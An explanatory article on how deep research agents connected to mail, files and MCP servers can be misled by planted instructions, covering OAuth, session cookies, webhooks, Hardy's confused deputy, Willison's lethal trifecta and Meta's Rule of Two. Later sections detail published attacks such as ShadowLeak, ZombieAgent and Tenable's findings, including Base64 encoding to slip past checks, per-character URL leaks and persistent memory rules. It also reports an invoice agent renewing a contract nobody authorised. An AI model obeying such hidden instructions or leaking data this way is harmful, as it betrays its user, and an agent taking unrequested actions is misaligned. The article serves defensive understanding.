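# Security risks of deep research agents that browse the web and connect to services through OAuth, cookies and webhooks

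## What a deep research agent does and what access it holds

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans how to answer a question, searches and reads many sources over minutes or longer, and writes a cited report. OpenAI launched one inside ChatGPT in 2025. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* that OpenAI regards it as the first "AI agent" in ChatGPT because it starts multi-stage web searches by itself.

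Some of what people want researched is not on the public web. A consultant who asks about a client's market may also want the agent to read last month's emails and a spreadsheet on the shared drive. Agents reach this material through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one application access to an account at another service without sharing the password, or through a browser where the user is already logged in. Agents may also use webhooks, which are web addresses to which one service sends a message when an event happens, to start work or announce that it is finished.

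A deep research agent poses a security risk because it reads text written by strangers and holds access that those strangers lack. A language model has no dependable way to tell its user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page or an email, so a person who can put text in front of the agent may be able to use its access against its owner. A program in this position is known as a confused deputy. The attacker needs no password, and the accounts involved can all be working as intended.

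### One task, from request to report

OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, a tutorial for developers who call the system from their own programs, uses a healthcare finance firm as its example. The firm wants a report on how semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, is affecting the costs of health systems worldwide.

A user who requests deep research in ChatGPT first describes the report and chooses sources from the public web, particular sites, uploaded files and connected accounts. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, then proposes a research plan. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit the plan before the work begins and interrupt the work while it runs. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, explains that smaller models ask the clarifying questions and rewrite the request and answers into one long prompt before the research model starts.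 OpenAI's sample instructions for the rewriting step call for keeping every detail the user gave, so anything private in the request stays in the research model's context for the whole run. Developers who call the research model directly get neither step unless they build it themselves, and the model starts on whatever it receives.

The research model breaks the question into sub-questions and uses tools to investigate them. It can search the web, open a page, look for a passage within a page, and write and run code to analyse figures. The result of each action goes into the model's context, the running text from which it produces its next step. If a page about drug prices mentions a dispute over reimbursement, the model may search for that dispute next. Following leads in this way is most of what makes the agent better than a single search, but it also means that text on the fortieth page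 can change what the agent does next.

OpenAI described its research models as able to work through hundreds of sources over tens of minutes. The finished report cites only some of them. In its current guide to web search, OpenAI tells developers that the model often consults more addresses than it cites. A reader who checks every citation may therefore never see a page that influenced the run.

The model needs a connector to reach private material. A connector links the agent to an outside service such as Gmail or Google Drive. OpenAI supplies connectors for popular services, and developers can connect others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications use tools and data sources run by other parties. The other party runs an MCP server, a program that lists its available tools, and the agent calls them over the network. OpenAI's research models required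 a narrow kind of MCP server with two tools, one that returns a list of results for a query and one that returns a document when given its identifier from that list. In the semaglutide example, such a server holds the firm's internal studies, and the model's instructions give these studies priority. The final report then cites internal files alongside public web pages.

By default, OpenAI requires a developer's application to approve each call to an MCP server. For deep research, it required developers to turn approval off, reasoning that human review adds less because searching and fetching only read data. ChatGPT's own version likewise uses only the read actions of connected accounts. A read-only call changes nothing at the other end, but it still sends data out, because whoever runs the server receives the search query. OpenAI warns in the same guide that a hostile server could use its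 search tool to collect private data.

Finally, the model writes the report, with each citation tied to a URL, a title and a passage of the text. ChatGPT shows a history of the run alongside the report, and developers receive a log of the individual calls.

Much of this account comes from outdated OpenAI documentation. In August 2026 the developer guide still named two specialised research models, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research. OpenAI had shut both down for developers on 23 July, according to its *Deprecations* page, which lists the general model gpt-5.6-sol as the substitute. ChatGPT's deep research had moved from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2 that February. By late November the web search guide recommended gpt-6.2-astra, set to a high level of reasoning, for multi-step research and long reports. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents this model, also a general one, as the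 choice for the hardest projects of any kind. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of two more models from the old guide, o3 on 11 December 2026 and gpt-4.1, its example of a clarifying model, on 14 January 2027.

The search loop stayed the same when the models changed. The web search guide lists the same three actions, but developers can also limit a search to as many as 100 domains, block up to 100, or restrict the tool to stored copies of pages instead of live ones. The limits on other tools have weakened. The specialised models accepted only tools for searching, reading and running code, and OpenAI directed developers who wanted other kinds of tool to the general o3 model. When a general model does the research, the developer decides whether the agent that reads the web can also send mail or change records.

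### How OAuth opens an account

OAuth lets a user give the agent access to Gmail while entering the Google password only with Google. If the user typed the password into ChatGPT instead, OpenAI would have access to the entire Google account, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password.

1. The user presses a button to connect Gmail. ChatGPT sends the user's browser to a page at Google, along with an identifier for ChatGPT, a return address, and the scopes it wants. Scopes are the permissions attached to the connection, such as reading mail or seeing the calendar.
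2. The user logs in at Google, reads the list of scopes, and approves or refuses.
3. If the user approves, Google sends the browser back to the return address with an authorization code attached. The code expires quickly and works once. It travels through the browser, where an extension or a log file might catch it, so it opens no mailbox by itself.
4. OpenAI's server sends the code straight to Google, with proof that it belongs to the application that began the process. Google replies with an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
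5. The server attaches the access token to each request for mail. Google checks that the token is still valid and that its scopes cover the request.
6. When the access token expires, often after about an hour, the server presents the refresh token and receives a new one. The user notices nothing.

The proof in the fourth step can be a secret that the application and Google agreed on beforehand, or a one-time secret that the application generates at the start. In the second method, called PKCE, the application sends a scrambled form of the secret in the first step and the secret itself in the fourth, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) lists PKCE in the sequence for custom MCP servers, where ChatGPT also registers itself with the server automatically before the user sees a login page.

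OpenAI now calls its connectors "apps". In a company's workspace, an administrator makes an app available, and each employee then connects their own account and consents to the scopes. Through the connection, ChatGPT can access only what the employee could already open, but that can be more than a task requires. Permission to read Gmail covers the whole mailbox, so a user who wants help with one client's correspondence also gives ChatGPT access to everything else in it, including medical letters and password-reset messages.

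Both kinds of token work for whoever presents them, so their storage matters. OpenAI says it keeps refresh tokens encrypted on its servers, creates short-lived access tokens from them as needed, holds those in memory during a call and discards them almost immediately afterwards. The surrounding software attaches the access token to the outgoing request without putting it in the model's prompt. OpenAI says an attacker is therefore unlikely to extract a token by misleading the model, which has none to reveal. This claim is plausible, but it covers only token theft, and the model can still cause the software to fetch a document with the token.

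For some company connections, an administrator can instead authorise a service once for the entire workspace, using privileged credentials, so individual employees never see a consent screen. OpenAI then copies the permitted documents into an encrypted index, which it refreshes hourly. It also copies the service's access rules so that employees find only what they may open. Deep research can also work without this index, by fetching material from the connected service as each request needs it.

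A connection ends when the user or an administrator turns off the app. OpenAI says it also revokes and deletes credentials when the user is deleted or loses access to the underlying material. Until then, the refresh token keeps the account accessible, even in weeks when the user runs no research.

### How a login becomes a cookie

Many websites offer no OAuth connection, so an agent has to log in and use them through a browser, as a person does.

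The web's basic protocol, HTTP, treats each request as independent, so a server that has just checked a user's password could not otherwise tell that the next request came from the same user. After the user logs in with a password, and perhaps a code from a phone, the server creates a record of the session and sends the browser a long random value that refers to it. The browser stores this value, called a session cookie, and attaches it to every later request to that site. The server uses the value to find the record and responds as it would to the account's owner.

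A site checks the password and phone code at login, and afterwards it mostly checks the session cookie. Someone who copies the cookie into another browser will therefore usually be logged in without needing the password or code. Some sites also check the device or ask for the password again before a payment, and logging out normally cancels the session. Session cookies lack the scopes that can limit an OAuth token to reading mail, so they generally allow whatever the user could do by clicking, from reading messages to changing the recovery address.

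The browser holds cookies for dozens of sites at once and keeps those sites apart mainly through the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading the content of another. An origin consists of the protocol, host name and port, so a bank and a recipe site have different origins. Without the policy, a script on the recipe site could request the bank's account page in the background. The browser might attach the user's bank cookie to the request, and the script could then read the balance from the reply. Under the policy, the browser withholds the reply from the script unless the bank has explicitly allowed that origin to read it.

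The policy restricts what a page can read from other sites more than what it can send to them. A page can still make the browser load an image from another site or submit a form to it, and web developers have separate defences against misuse of these requests. The policy also applies only to the code in web pages, so it doesn't stop a person from reading a figure in one tab and typing it into another. An AI agent that can see both tabs can do the same.

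### What a webhook carries

A deep research run can take a long time, so the program that requested it needs a way to learn when the report is ready. The program could poll the server, which means asking every few seconds. OpenAI offered developers webhooks as the alternative in *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*. The developer gives OpenAI a web address, and OpenAI sends a message there when the run finishes. The developer's program then collects the report.

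An incoming message can also start the agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able since 25 August 2026 to set up tasks that begin when a Gmail message arrives, when somebody posts in a Slack channel, or when a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) changes on GitHub. The feature is in ChatGPT Work, a part of ChatGPT that carries out tasks. OpenAI suggests using it to summarise an email announcing that registration has opened, or to draft next steps after a client comments in Slack. Actions that need approval wait until the user has reviewed them.

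A notice that a report is ready follows from something the user started, but when an incoming email starts a task, the sender chooses the timing and writes the first thing the agent reads. Anyone who knows a Gmail address can write to it, and anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to most public projects. The receiving program must also verify that a message came from the service it names, usually by checking a signature.

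### The provider's cloud and the user's own browser

ChatGPT's deep research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the user can close the laptop while it works. It accesses mail and files with OAuth tokens that OpenAI stores. OpenAI does not list logged-in websites among deep research's sources.

ChatGPT Work does handle some of those, in a browser that also runs in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI says that when a site requires a login, ChatGPT brings up the login screen and the user enters the credentials and any security code there. The model doesn't see the user name or password, and OpenAI doesn't store them. However, the session may stay signed in for later tasks, which would normally mean that the cloud browser keeps the session cookie. OpenAI's assurance about the password doesn't cover this cookie, which gives access to the account without another login.

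An agentic browser is a web browser, or browser extension, in which an AI model can read pages and act on them for the user. It runs on the user's computer and uses the browser's existing sessions. The language model often runs on the provider's servers. The browser sends it the page's text or a screenshot, and the model sends back an action, such as a click or text to type. The browser attaches cookies to the resulting requests as usual, so the model can work without seeing their values, though an agent that can also run scripts in a page or read files on the disk might read some of them.

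A cloud browser starts with no saved logins, so the agent can use only the accounts the user deliberately logs in to there. An agent in the user's everyday browser may start with access to all of the user's accounts, most of them irrelevant to the task, and it gets that access without a consent screen. It may also reach pages on a home or office network that can't be reached from outside. But the user can watch an agent work in a local browser, whereas OpenAI advertises the cloud version as something the user can step away from.

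In all these arrangements, a careful provider can keep passwords, tokens and cookies hidden from the model. But email often contains other things that work as credentials, such as login codes, password reset links, and links that open a shared folder for anyone who has them. A model with permission to read the mailbox sees all of these as ordinary content.

### Indirect prompt injection, exfiltration and zero-click attacks

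A prompt injection is an attempt to slip extra instructions into a model's input. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a page about drug prices might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI reading it to recommend one manufacturer. A person wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent would read it with the rest of the page. The technique works because the model receives the user's request and the page's text in one context. Developers can mark which part is which and train models to respect the marks, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction the way a browser enforces the same-origin policy. OpenAI tells developers that its models have several layers of defence against known techniques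 and that no automated filter will catch every case.

The instructions can come from private sources as well as public ones. A shared document, a comment in a sales database or a reply from an MCP server may contain text that an outsider wrote, and the agent reads it the same way it reads a web page.

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. In OpenAI's example, an agent assessing sales leads reads a customer's record and then, misled by a web page, includes the customer's name and email address in its next web request. The request itself carries the data out, so permission to browse can be enough for a leak, even if the agent sends no email and changes no file. A link in the finished report can also leak data if its URL contains private details and the user clicks on it.

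A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the agent. Conventional phishing emails require the victim to open an attachment or follow a link. In a zero-click attack, the attacker might send a dull-looking email that the user never opens. When the user asks the agent to summarize the week's mail, the agent reads that email with the others, and any hidden instructions take effect. If a webhook starts the agent whenever mail arrives, this happens without the user asking for a summary.

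## Design analysis: why valid credentials do not stop a misled agent

Gmail can check an access token and its scopes, but it cannot check whether the user wanted a particular message fetched. A session cookie gives a website even less to check. A request caused by a planted instruction still carries a genuine credential and looks like any other.

The problem can arise without an attacker. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI tells company security teams that "a runtime credential is not task authority", meaning that the credential a running agent holds doesn't determine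 what its current task allows.

### Hardy's compiler

Programmers met this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX, and customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them in SYSX, so Hardy and his colleagues gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

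The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler each time the list grew. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not specify which one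 to use for a given file.

Tymshare then added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would now fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to favour capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies one object and authorises its holder to use it. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler one for the output file and the company gives it another for the statistics file, so the compiler has no general authority that anyone could misdirect.

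Connecting Gmail to a deep research agent that already reads the web is like giving the compiler its licence. The page-reading software hasn't changed, but a misleading page can now affect the user's mail.

The agent is harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output for different purposes, so its programmers could attach the right authority to each. A language model works from a single context, so a planted instruction could influence any choice it made between authorities. Software outside the model would have to track where each request came from.

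Capabilities work best when the user can say beforehand what the agent needs, such as three documents instead of a whole drive. Research often makes that impossible because the agent learns what it needs by reading. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Peking University, raises the same difficulty with defences that fix an agent's steps before it reads anything untrusted. It argues that these defences can protect actions outside the research, such as sending the report, but not the direction of the research.

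A narrow credential also doesn't control what happens to data after the agent reads it. An agent permitted to read only one customer record can still copy that record into any message it may send. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they call the first formal characterisation of programs free from the kind of attack Hardy described. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence what a program should protect.

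### The lethal trifecta

Tymshare's customer destroyed a file without having to extract any data, but data theft also requires a way to send the data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", listed three conditions that make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an ability to communicate externally. He argued that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into collecting private data and sending it out. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, the attacker can't reach the model, or the data has no outgoing channel.

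A deep research agent meets all three conditions once its user connects a mailbox and leaves web search on. Email alone meets two of them, since the mailbox is private and anyone who knows the address can write to it. Willison also pointed to GitHub's official MCP server, which met all three on its own. It could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, open private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it found there. MCP makes it easy to assemble such combinations from several sources, and the user who does so may be the only person who sees the whole set.

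Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the odds may be lower for an attacker who repeats a failed wording and higher for one who learns from each failure. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers reported this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel through which data left.

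### Meta's Rule of Two

In Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the company turned a similar analysis into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as by deleting a file or paying a deposit. Meta says that an agent that needs all three properties and can't start again with a fresh context should not run autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable check.

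The two schemes differ most in the last property. Willison's covers only theft, so it leaves out an agent that reads a hostile email and deletes the user's files. Meta's covers this agent because it includes changes of state, such as deletion. Willison (2025) welcomed that addition for this reason in *New prompt injection papers*. Meta also allows an agent to have all the properties if it is supervised, whereas Willison had told people who combine their own tools that the only way to stay safe was to avoid the combination.

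But the wider rule treats every pair of properties as acceptable, which Willison came to think was a mistake. In a passage he added to *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data, for example by vandalising a public page. He conceded that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

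One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that browses the web. Meta would run the assistant's browser without saved logins, limit its access to private information beyond the initial prompt, and tell the user how their data might be shared. A deep research agent connected to a mailbox breaks the limit on private information and has all three properties. Meta would also let an agent start on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems, which separates the research into phases.

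Meta's rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta counts among the lower-consequence results of prompt injection. This is a large omission for a research agent. Luo and colleagues regard a misleading report that the reader trusts as the main harm such agents can do, and an attacker can cause it without accessing any account.

### What each kind of access adds

The table below applies these conditions to the kinds of access a research agent may have. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a provider can restrict any of them.

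| Access | What it authorises | Who can write text the agent reads there | Where data can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and page reading | Searches and requests to public sites | Anyone who publishes a page, or edits one such as a forum thread | Search queries and the addresses of requested pages |
| OAuth token for reading mail | Reading the whole mailbox | Anyone who knows the email address | The agent's other tools, and links or images in its report |
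| OAuth token for reading files | Opening files within the token's scopes and the user's own permissions | Colleagues, outside collaborators, and authors of saved documents | The agent's other tools, and links or images in its report |
| OAuth token that permits changes | Actions such as sending mail or editing records, depending on scope | Anyone who can write to the connected service | Sent messages, shared files and altered records |
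| MCP server | Calls to the tools on the server's list | The server's operator, and anyone whose text the server returns | Each query and other input goes to the operator |
| Session cookie | Usually whatever the user could do by clicking | Authors of any page or message the agent views | Messages, forms, uploads and requests to other sites |
| Webhook that starts the agent | Starting a task, with no account access of its own | Anyone who can cause the event, such as the sender of an email | Whatever tools the task may use |
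| Webhook that reports a result | Sending a notice to a registered address | Usually nobody, since the agent has finished | The registered address |

An agent can often read data through one connection and leak it through another. A read-only Gmail connection can't send an email, but the same agent can include a sentence from an email in a web search query. Reviewing each connection separately would miss this.

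Company databases can contain strangers' text too, because many firms fill them from public forms. In September 2025, Willison described an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce in which researchers at Noma Security put their instructions into a sales enquiry form. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw.

### A customer record inside a search query

OpenAI's example of an agent that assesses sales leads shows how permitted steps can add up to a leak. The agent reads customer records through an MCP server and looks up background on each lead with web search. OpenAI's illustration runs as follows:

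1. The agent fetches one lead's record, which includes a name and an email address.
2. It searches the web for information about the engineering team at the lead's company. The results include a page that an attacker built to rank well for such searches.
3. The page contains text that its styling hides from human readers. The text instructs the model to include the full record in a later search about the company's valuation.
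4. The model runs that search. The query opens with ordinary words about the valuation and continues with the customer's details, encoded as if they were part of a web address.

Every credential in this sequence was valid. The agent had permission to read the record and to search, and each request complied with the rules of the service that received it. The fault lay in the flow of data from one tool to the other, which neither service could detect.

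OpenAI labels its trace as simplified, and the trace omits a step. According to OpenAI's commentary, the record reaches the attacker's site, but a search query normally goes to a search provider. The attacker would receive the record only if the search tool contacted an address the attacker controls or if the attacker could see the provider's queries.

Some search tools do contact such addresses. Willison reported in September 2025 that Abi Raghuram had found one in Notion, a workspace application whose AI agent could search the web. A PDF contained hidden instructions for the agent to read a client list, put the names and revenue figures into a web address, and give the address to the search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms. Willison, writing the day after Notion released the feature, reported no fix and suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses.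 If the tool handled only search terms, the attacker in OpenAI's example might receive nothing, but the customer's details would still have gone to the search provider, which has no legitimate reason to receive them.

An attacker who runs an MCP server can steal data without using a web page or a search engine. OpenAI describes a hostile server that responds to a search with no results and a request that the model put all the customer's information into its next query. If the model complies, the information goes directly to the server's operator. Even a read-only server can therefore provide both the untrusted content and the channel through which data leaves.

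An agent can also leak data by reading pages even when it can't compose the addresses itself. Anthropic had limited the page-fetching tool of its chatbot Claude to addresses the user typed, addresses a search returned, and links on pages the tool had already fetched. Willison recounted in July 2026 that Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and induced Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. Each page request revealed one letter, so a ten-letter name would take ten requests. Anthropic has since closed this route by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

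### Read-only tools and human approval

OpenAI said it ran deep research without approval of MCP calls because searching and fetching are read-only and its specialised models did not support such reviews.

The read-only argument addresses damage to a service's records, but not the risk of a query disclosing data to whoever runs the service. OpenAI acknowledges this distinction in its 2026 guide for security teams, warning that reading may change nothing but "disclosure cannot always be undone". In its developer guide, OpenAI says it usually requires approval for each MCP call by default because servers define their own tools and may ask for data the developer would rather not share. That reason applies equally to search tools.

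OpenAI could have defended its decision better by pointing out that a research run may make many calls, and that people who approve long series of requests stop reading them. In an Anthropic study of coding agents, which Willison discussed in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request, and only 13.6% refused it. The figure is only indirect evidence about research, because a coding command differs from a search query and Anthropic used the result to promote its own automatic system for approving actions. Still, it gives little reason to expect a tired user to notice a customer's email address near the end of a long query.

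Requiring approval for MCP calls would not have prevented the leak in the sales example. The only MCP call there fetches the customer's record before the agent encounters the hostile page, and any reviewer would allow it. The record then leaves through web search. Approval could help against the hostile MCP server, where the suspicious query is itself an MCP call. The objection to OpenAI's reasoning is that a developer who accepts that read-only calls are safe has no reason to inspect or restrict the queries through which the data leaves. This objection does not imply that a person must approve every search.

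### Trust boundaries and attacker levels

Luo and colleagues describe the same exposure as a set of five trust boundaries, places where information passes between parties that have no particular reason to trust each other. They number these B1 to B5:

- B1 lies between the user and the agent, since a user may make a malicious request.
- B2 lies between the agent and the search engines and web pages it consults.
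- B3 concerns outside parties who can insert search results or observe the agent's queries.
- B4 is internal, and covers the way that material already read determines the next search.
- B5 lies between the finished report and the people or programs that rely on it.

In the sales example, the hidden text enters across B2, changes the next search at B4, and leads the agent to send the record out across B3. B4 is the hardest of these to close because the agent's job is to follow up on what it reads. The survey has no separate boundary for connected accounts, so an email with planted instructions doesn't clearly fall under any of its boundaries, although it does include private documents among the things an agent should keep confidential.

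The paper also sorts attackers into levels, from C0, where errors occur without an attacker, to C6. Of the 34 studies in its core corpus, 23 consider an attacker who can publish web pages (C1), three consider someone who edits existing pages on other people's sites (C2), and two consider someone who inserts entries into search results (C3). Five consider malicious users (C4), and two consider observers who watch the agent's queries or network traffic (C5). A study can count at more than one level.

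No study in the corpus examines C6, an attacker who controls a search service, a web crawler, a tool server or a subordinate agent. OpenAI, a leading provider, warns developers about hostile MCP servers, which belong at this level, but the corpus contains no measurements of the threat. Only four of the 34 studies deal with confidentiality. The corpus excludes vendor blogs, news reports and studies that look only at agents operating websites, so the absence of C6 studies doesn't show that nobody has tried such an attack.

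Design analysis shows that valid credentials block none of the steps in the sales example, but it cannot establish how often such attacks succeed. For the attacker to get the record, the agent has to find the page, the model has to follow the hidden text, and the query has to reach somewhere the attacker can read it. OpenAI writes only that the model "might comply", and Willison's 2025 estimate of a "very good chance" was a judgement about the models of that time. The chance can be small. In the survey's own experiment, adding a plain instruction to promotional pages rarely changed the agent's recommendation.

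## Demonstrated attacks through connected mail, files and tools

Researchers have tried the steps of the sales example on real products, using their own accounts and servers. ChatGPT has the longest public record of such attacks. From mid-2025, researchers repeatedly found ways to make it send out private data. OpenAI changed the product in response, and researchers then looked for ways around the changes.

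### Data crossing from one connector to another

Security researcher Johann Rehberger ran the simplest of these tests in 2025 and described it in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* on Embrace The Red. He wrote a small MCP server and connected it to ChatGPT alongside Linear, an issue tracker for software teams. The server offered only the search and fetch tools that OpenAI allowed, and it logged every query ChatGPT sent.

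He planted instructions in Linear tickets and in the description of a tool on his own server, which the model reads to learn what the tool is for. He then asked ChatGPT for a table of all open issues. ChatGPT asked whether it should search both sources, then worked without further input from him. The tool description included an instruction to write queries like a caveman, and ChatGPT did so. It also sent the server sensitive information from the tickets. One query combined details of a live service with credentials, which ChatGPT had collected from several tickets.

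Another ticket held instructions left over from an old test of Devin, a coding agent. ChatGPT also read that ticket and seemed to start looking for a tool that could post to Slack, even though the instructions weren't aimed at ChatGPT.

The data leaked through search queries, which the restriction to read-only tools still allowed. OpenAI had already documented that ChatGPT might use information from connectors in its web searches, so part of what Rehberger saw was intended behaviour. He reports no fix. His test shows that nothing in the product kept the two sources apart, but not how often data would cross between them without an attacker, since he planted the instructions to make a leak more likely. A user could have seen the queries in ChatGPT's side panel, but only by watching a task that often runs for more than ten minutes.

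### ShadowLeak

Rehberger controlled a server that the user had chosen to connect. An attacker using ShadowLeak needed only the victim's email address. The security company Radware found this attack on users who had connected Gmail to deep research and left web browsing on. Radware's *ShadowLeak* gives the sequence:

1. The attacker sends the victim a dull email about a company restructuring. It contains instructions for an AI assistant, which tiny or white type can hide from a human reader.
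2. The same inbox holds a genuine message from the personnel department with an employee's name and address.
3. The user asks for deep research on the day's emails about the process for new employees.
4. The agent reads both messages, takes the name and address from the genuine one, encodes them and adds them to a web address that the attacker supplied.
5. The agent's browsing tool opens that address. The attacker finds the encoded details in the log of the server that received the request.

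The first versions of the email failed. The agent refused when the email plainly directed it to send personal details to an outside address, and again when the researchers presented the transfer as the user's own request. It treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools, learned that one opened web addresses directly, and named that tool in the email. ChatGPT displayed parts of the model's reasoning, which helped them see why each version failed.

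Telling the agent to retry after a failure got some requests through, a few of them without the personal data. The attack finally worked when the agent was told to encode the details in Base64, a reversible way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and that this was a security measure. Radware inferred from the agent's behaviour that the model encoded the data before a later check examined the request, so the check found only a harmless-looking string.

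A business usually watches for stolen data at points it controls, such as the employee's laptop, the browser, and the gateway between the office and the internet. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data passed through none of these, because OpenAI's servers fetched the mail with the user's authorisation and sent the data to the attacker. The laptop communicated with ChatGPT as it would during any research task. The business could strip hidden text from incoming mail before the agent reads it, as Radware suggests, but this would miss instructions in visible text.

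In two earlier attacks, EchoLeak by Aim Security and AgentFlayer by Zenity, the agent's answer included content such as an image whose web address contained the stolen data. The user's own software sent the data out when it loaded the image to display it. A company might be able to notice or block that request. OpenAI also had a check, url_safe, that restricted which image addresses ChatGPT would load. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that deep research opened by itself, so an attacker could choose any destination.

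Radware claims a 100% success rate in repeated tests of the final version but doesn't say how many tests it ran. An attack that works 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in ten tests out of ten. The sample request also helped the attacker by telling the agent to check every source that might bear on new employees, which made the agent very likely to open an email about restructuring and treat its contents as relevant. The 100% figure applies to the best wording the researchers had found by then, used on that summer's version of ChatGPT, and excludes the wordings that failed.

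In its report, Radware recommends continuous monitoring of what agents do and, on the same page, invites readers to join a private trial of its protection product for agents. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the company's claims about scale, but a weaker reason to doubt that the attack worked, because OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability.

A single demonstration can prove that an attack route through a product existed on a given date, but it doesn't show how likely other users were to lose data, since their mail and requests differ. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of planted instructions in agents that use tools, found that results can vary greatly with the setting. A model called through its developer interface leaked a secret in up to 100% of trials, while the ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. The researchers could not see inside the product and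 did not claim to know what caused the difference. The 48 trials without a leak don't prove that the product is safe, because they are compatible with a true leak rate of about 6%.

Radware reported ShadowLeak through the vulnerability-reporting company Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025 and supplied a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its account later that month, arguing that the same method would work through shared files, calendar invitations, chat messages and GitHub pages, though it had demonstrated the attack only through Gmail. Rehberger's work with Linear tickets lends this some support.

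### ZombieAgent

In ShadowLeak, the agent wrote private data into a URL. According to Radware's report *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening URLs exactly as it found them, even when explicitly instructed to add something.

The researchers got around this rule with addresses that needed no alteration. Their email listed one address for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space, 37 in all. ChatGPT found the private information, converted it to lower case, and opened the address for each character in turn. The attacker could then read the text from the order of requests in a server log. Since requests may arrive out of order, the researchers also prepared addresses that each stood for a character in a particular position. Ten positions require 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits.

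The attack was no longer limited to deep research, because asking ChatGPT to do any task involving Gmail could trigger it.

Radware also made the attack persist across chats by using ChatGPT's memory, which is on by default and stores information about the user for later chats. OpenAI had anticipated some misuse and blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and from opening an attacker's addresses from memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector.

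This version required the user to share a file with ChatGPT once. Instructions in the file led ChatGPT to store two rules in memory. Whenever the user sent a message, it would look up a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions there, and it would save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Keeping the attacker's addresses in the email avoided the ban on opening addresses from memory. From then on ChatGPT leaked data before each answer, including in new chats, and deleting the file would not have removed the rules. The researchers also showed that an attack could do harm without sending any data out, by changing a medical history in ChatGPT's memory so that it gave harmful advice.

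To spread the attack, the researchers had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox and leak them. The attacker's server would then send the same malicious email to each address. Radware calls this a demonstrated technique but doesn't report a chain of infected mailboxes. Such a chain would require recipients to have connected their own mail to ChatGPT and to ask it to do something there. The method is also slow, since leaking ten 20-character addresses would take 200 requests.

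Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025. Three days later it sent an improved version, again claiming 100% success without saying how many tests it had run. Bugcrowd confirmed on 30 September that it had reproduced the attack, so the evidence that it worked does not come from Radware alone. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the first report.

By then another company, Tenable, had found a similar leak in ChatGPT. Its *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques. In one, Tenable's researchers sent data out one character at a time through Bing tracking links, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Bugs Put Private Data at Risk*. ChatGPT's url_safe check trusted Bing, and the links redirected visitors to other sites. Tenable also planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, SecurityWeek reported. *Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to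 attack, Tenable warns* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that OpenAI had fixed only some of the seven problems when they became public. The link-by-link leak from Claude used the same idea in 2026. Because the method has worked on more than one product, it is hard to attribute to one lucky prompt.

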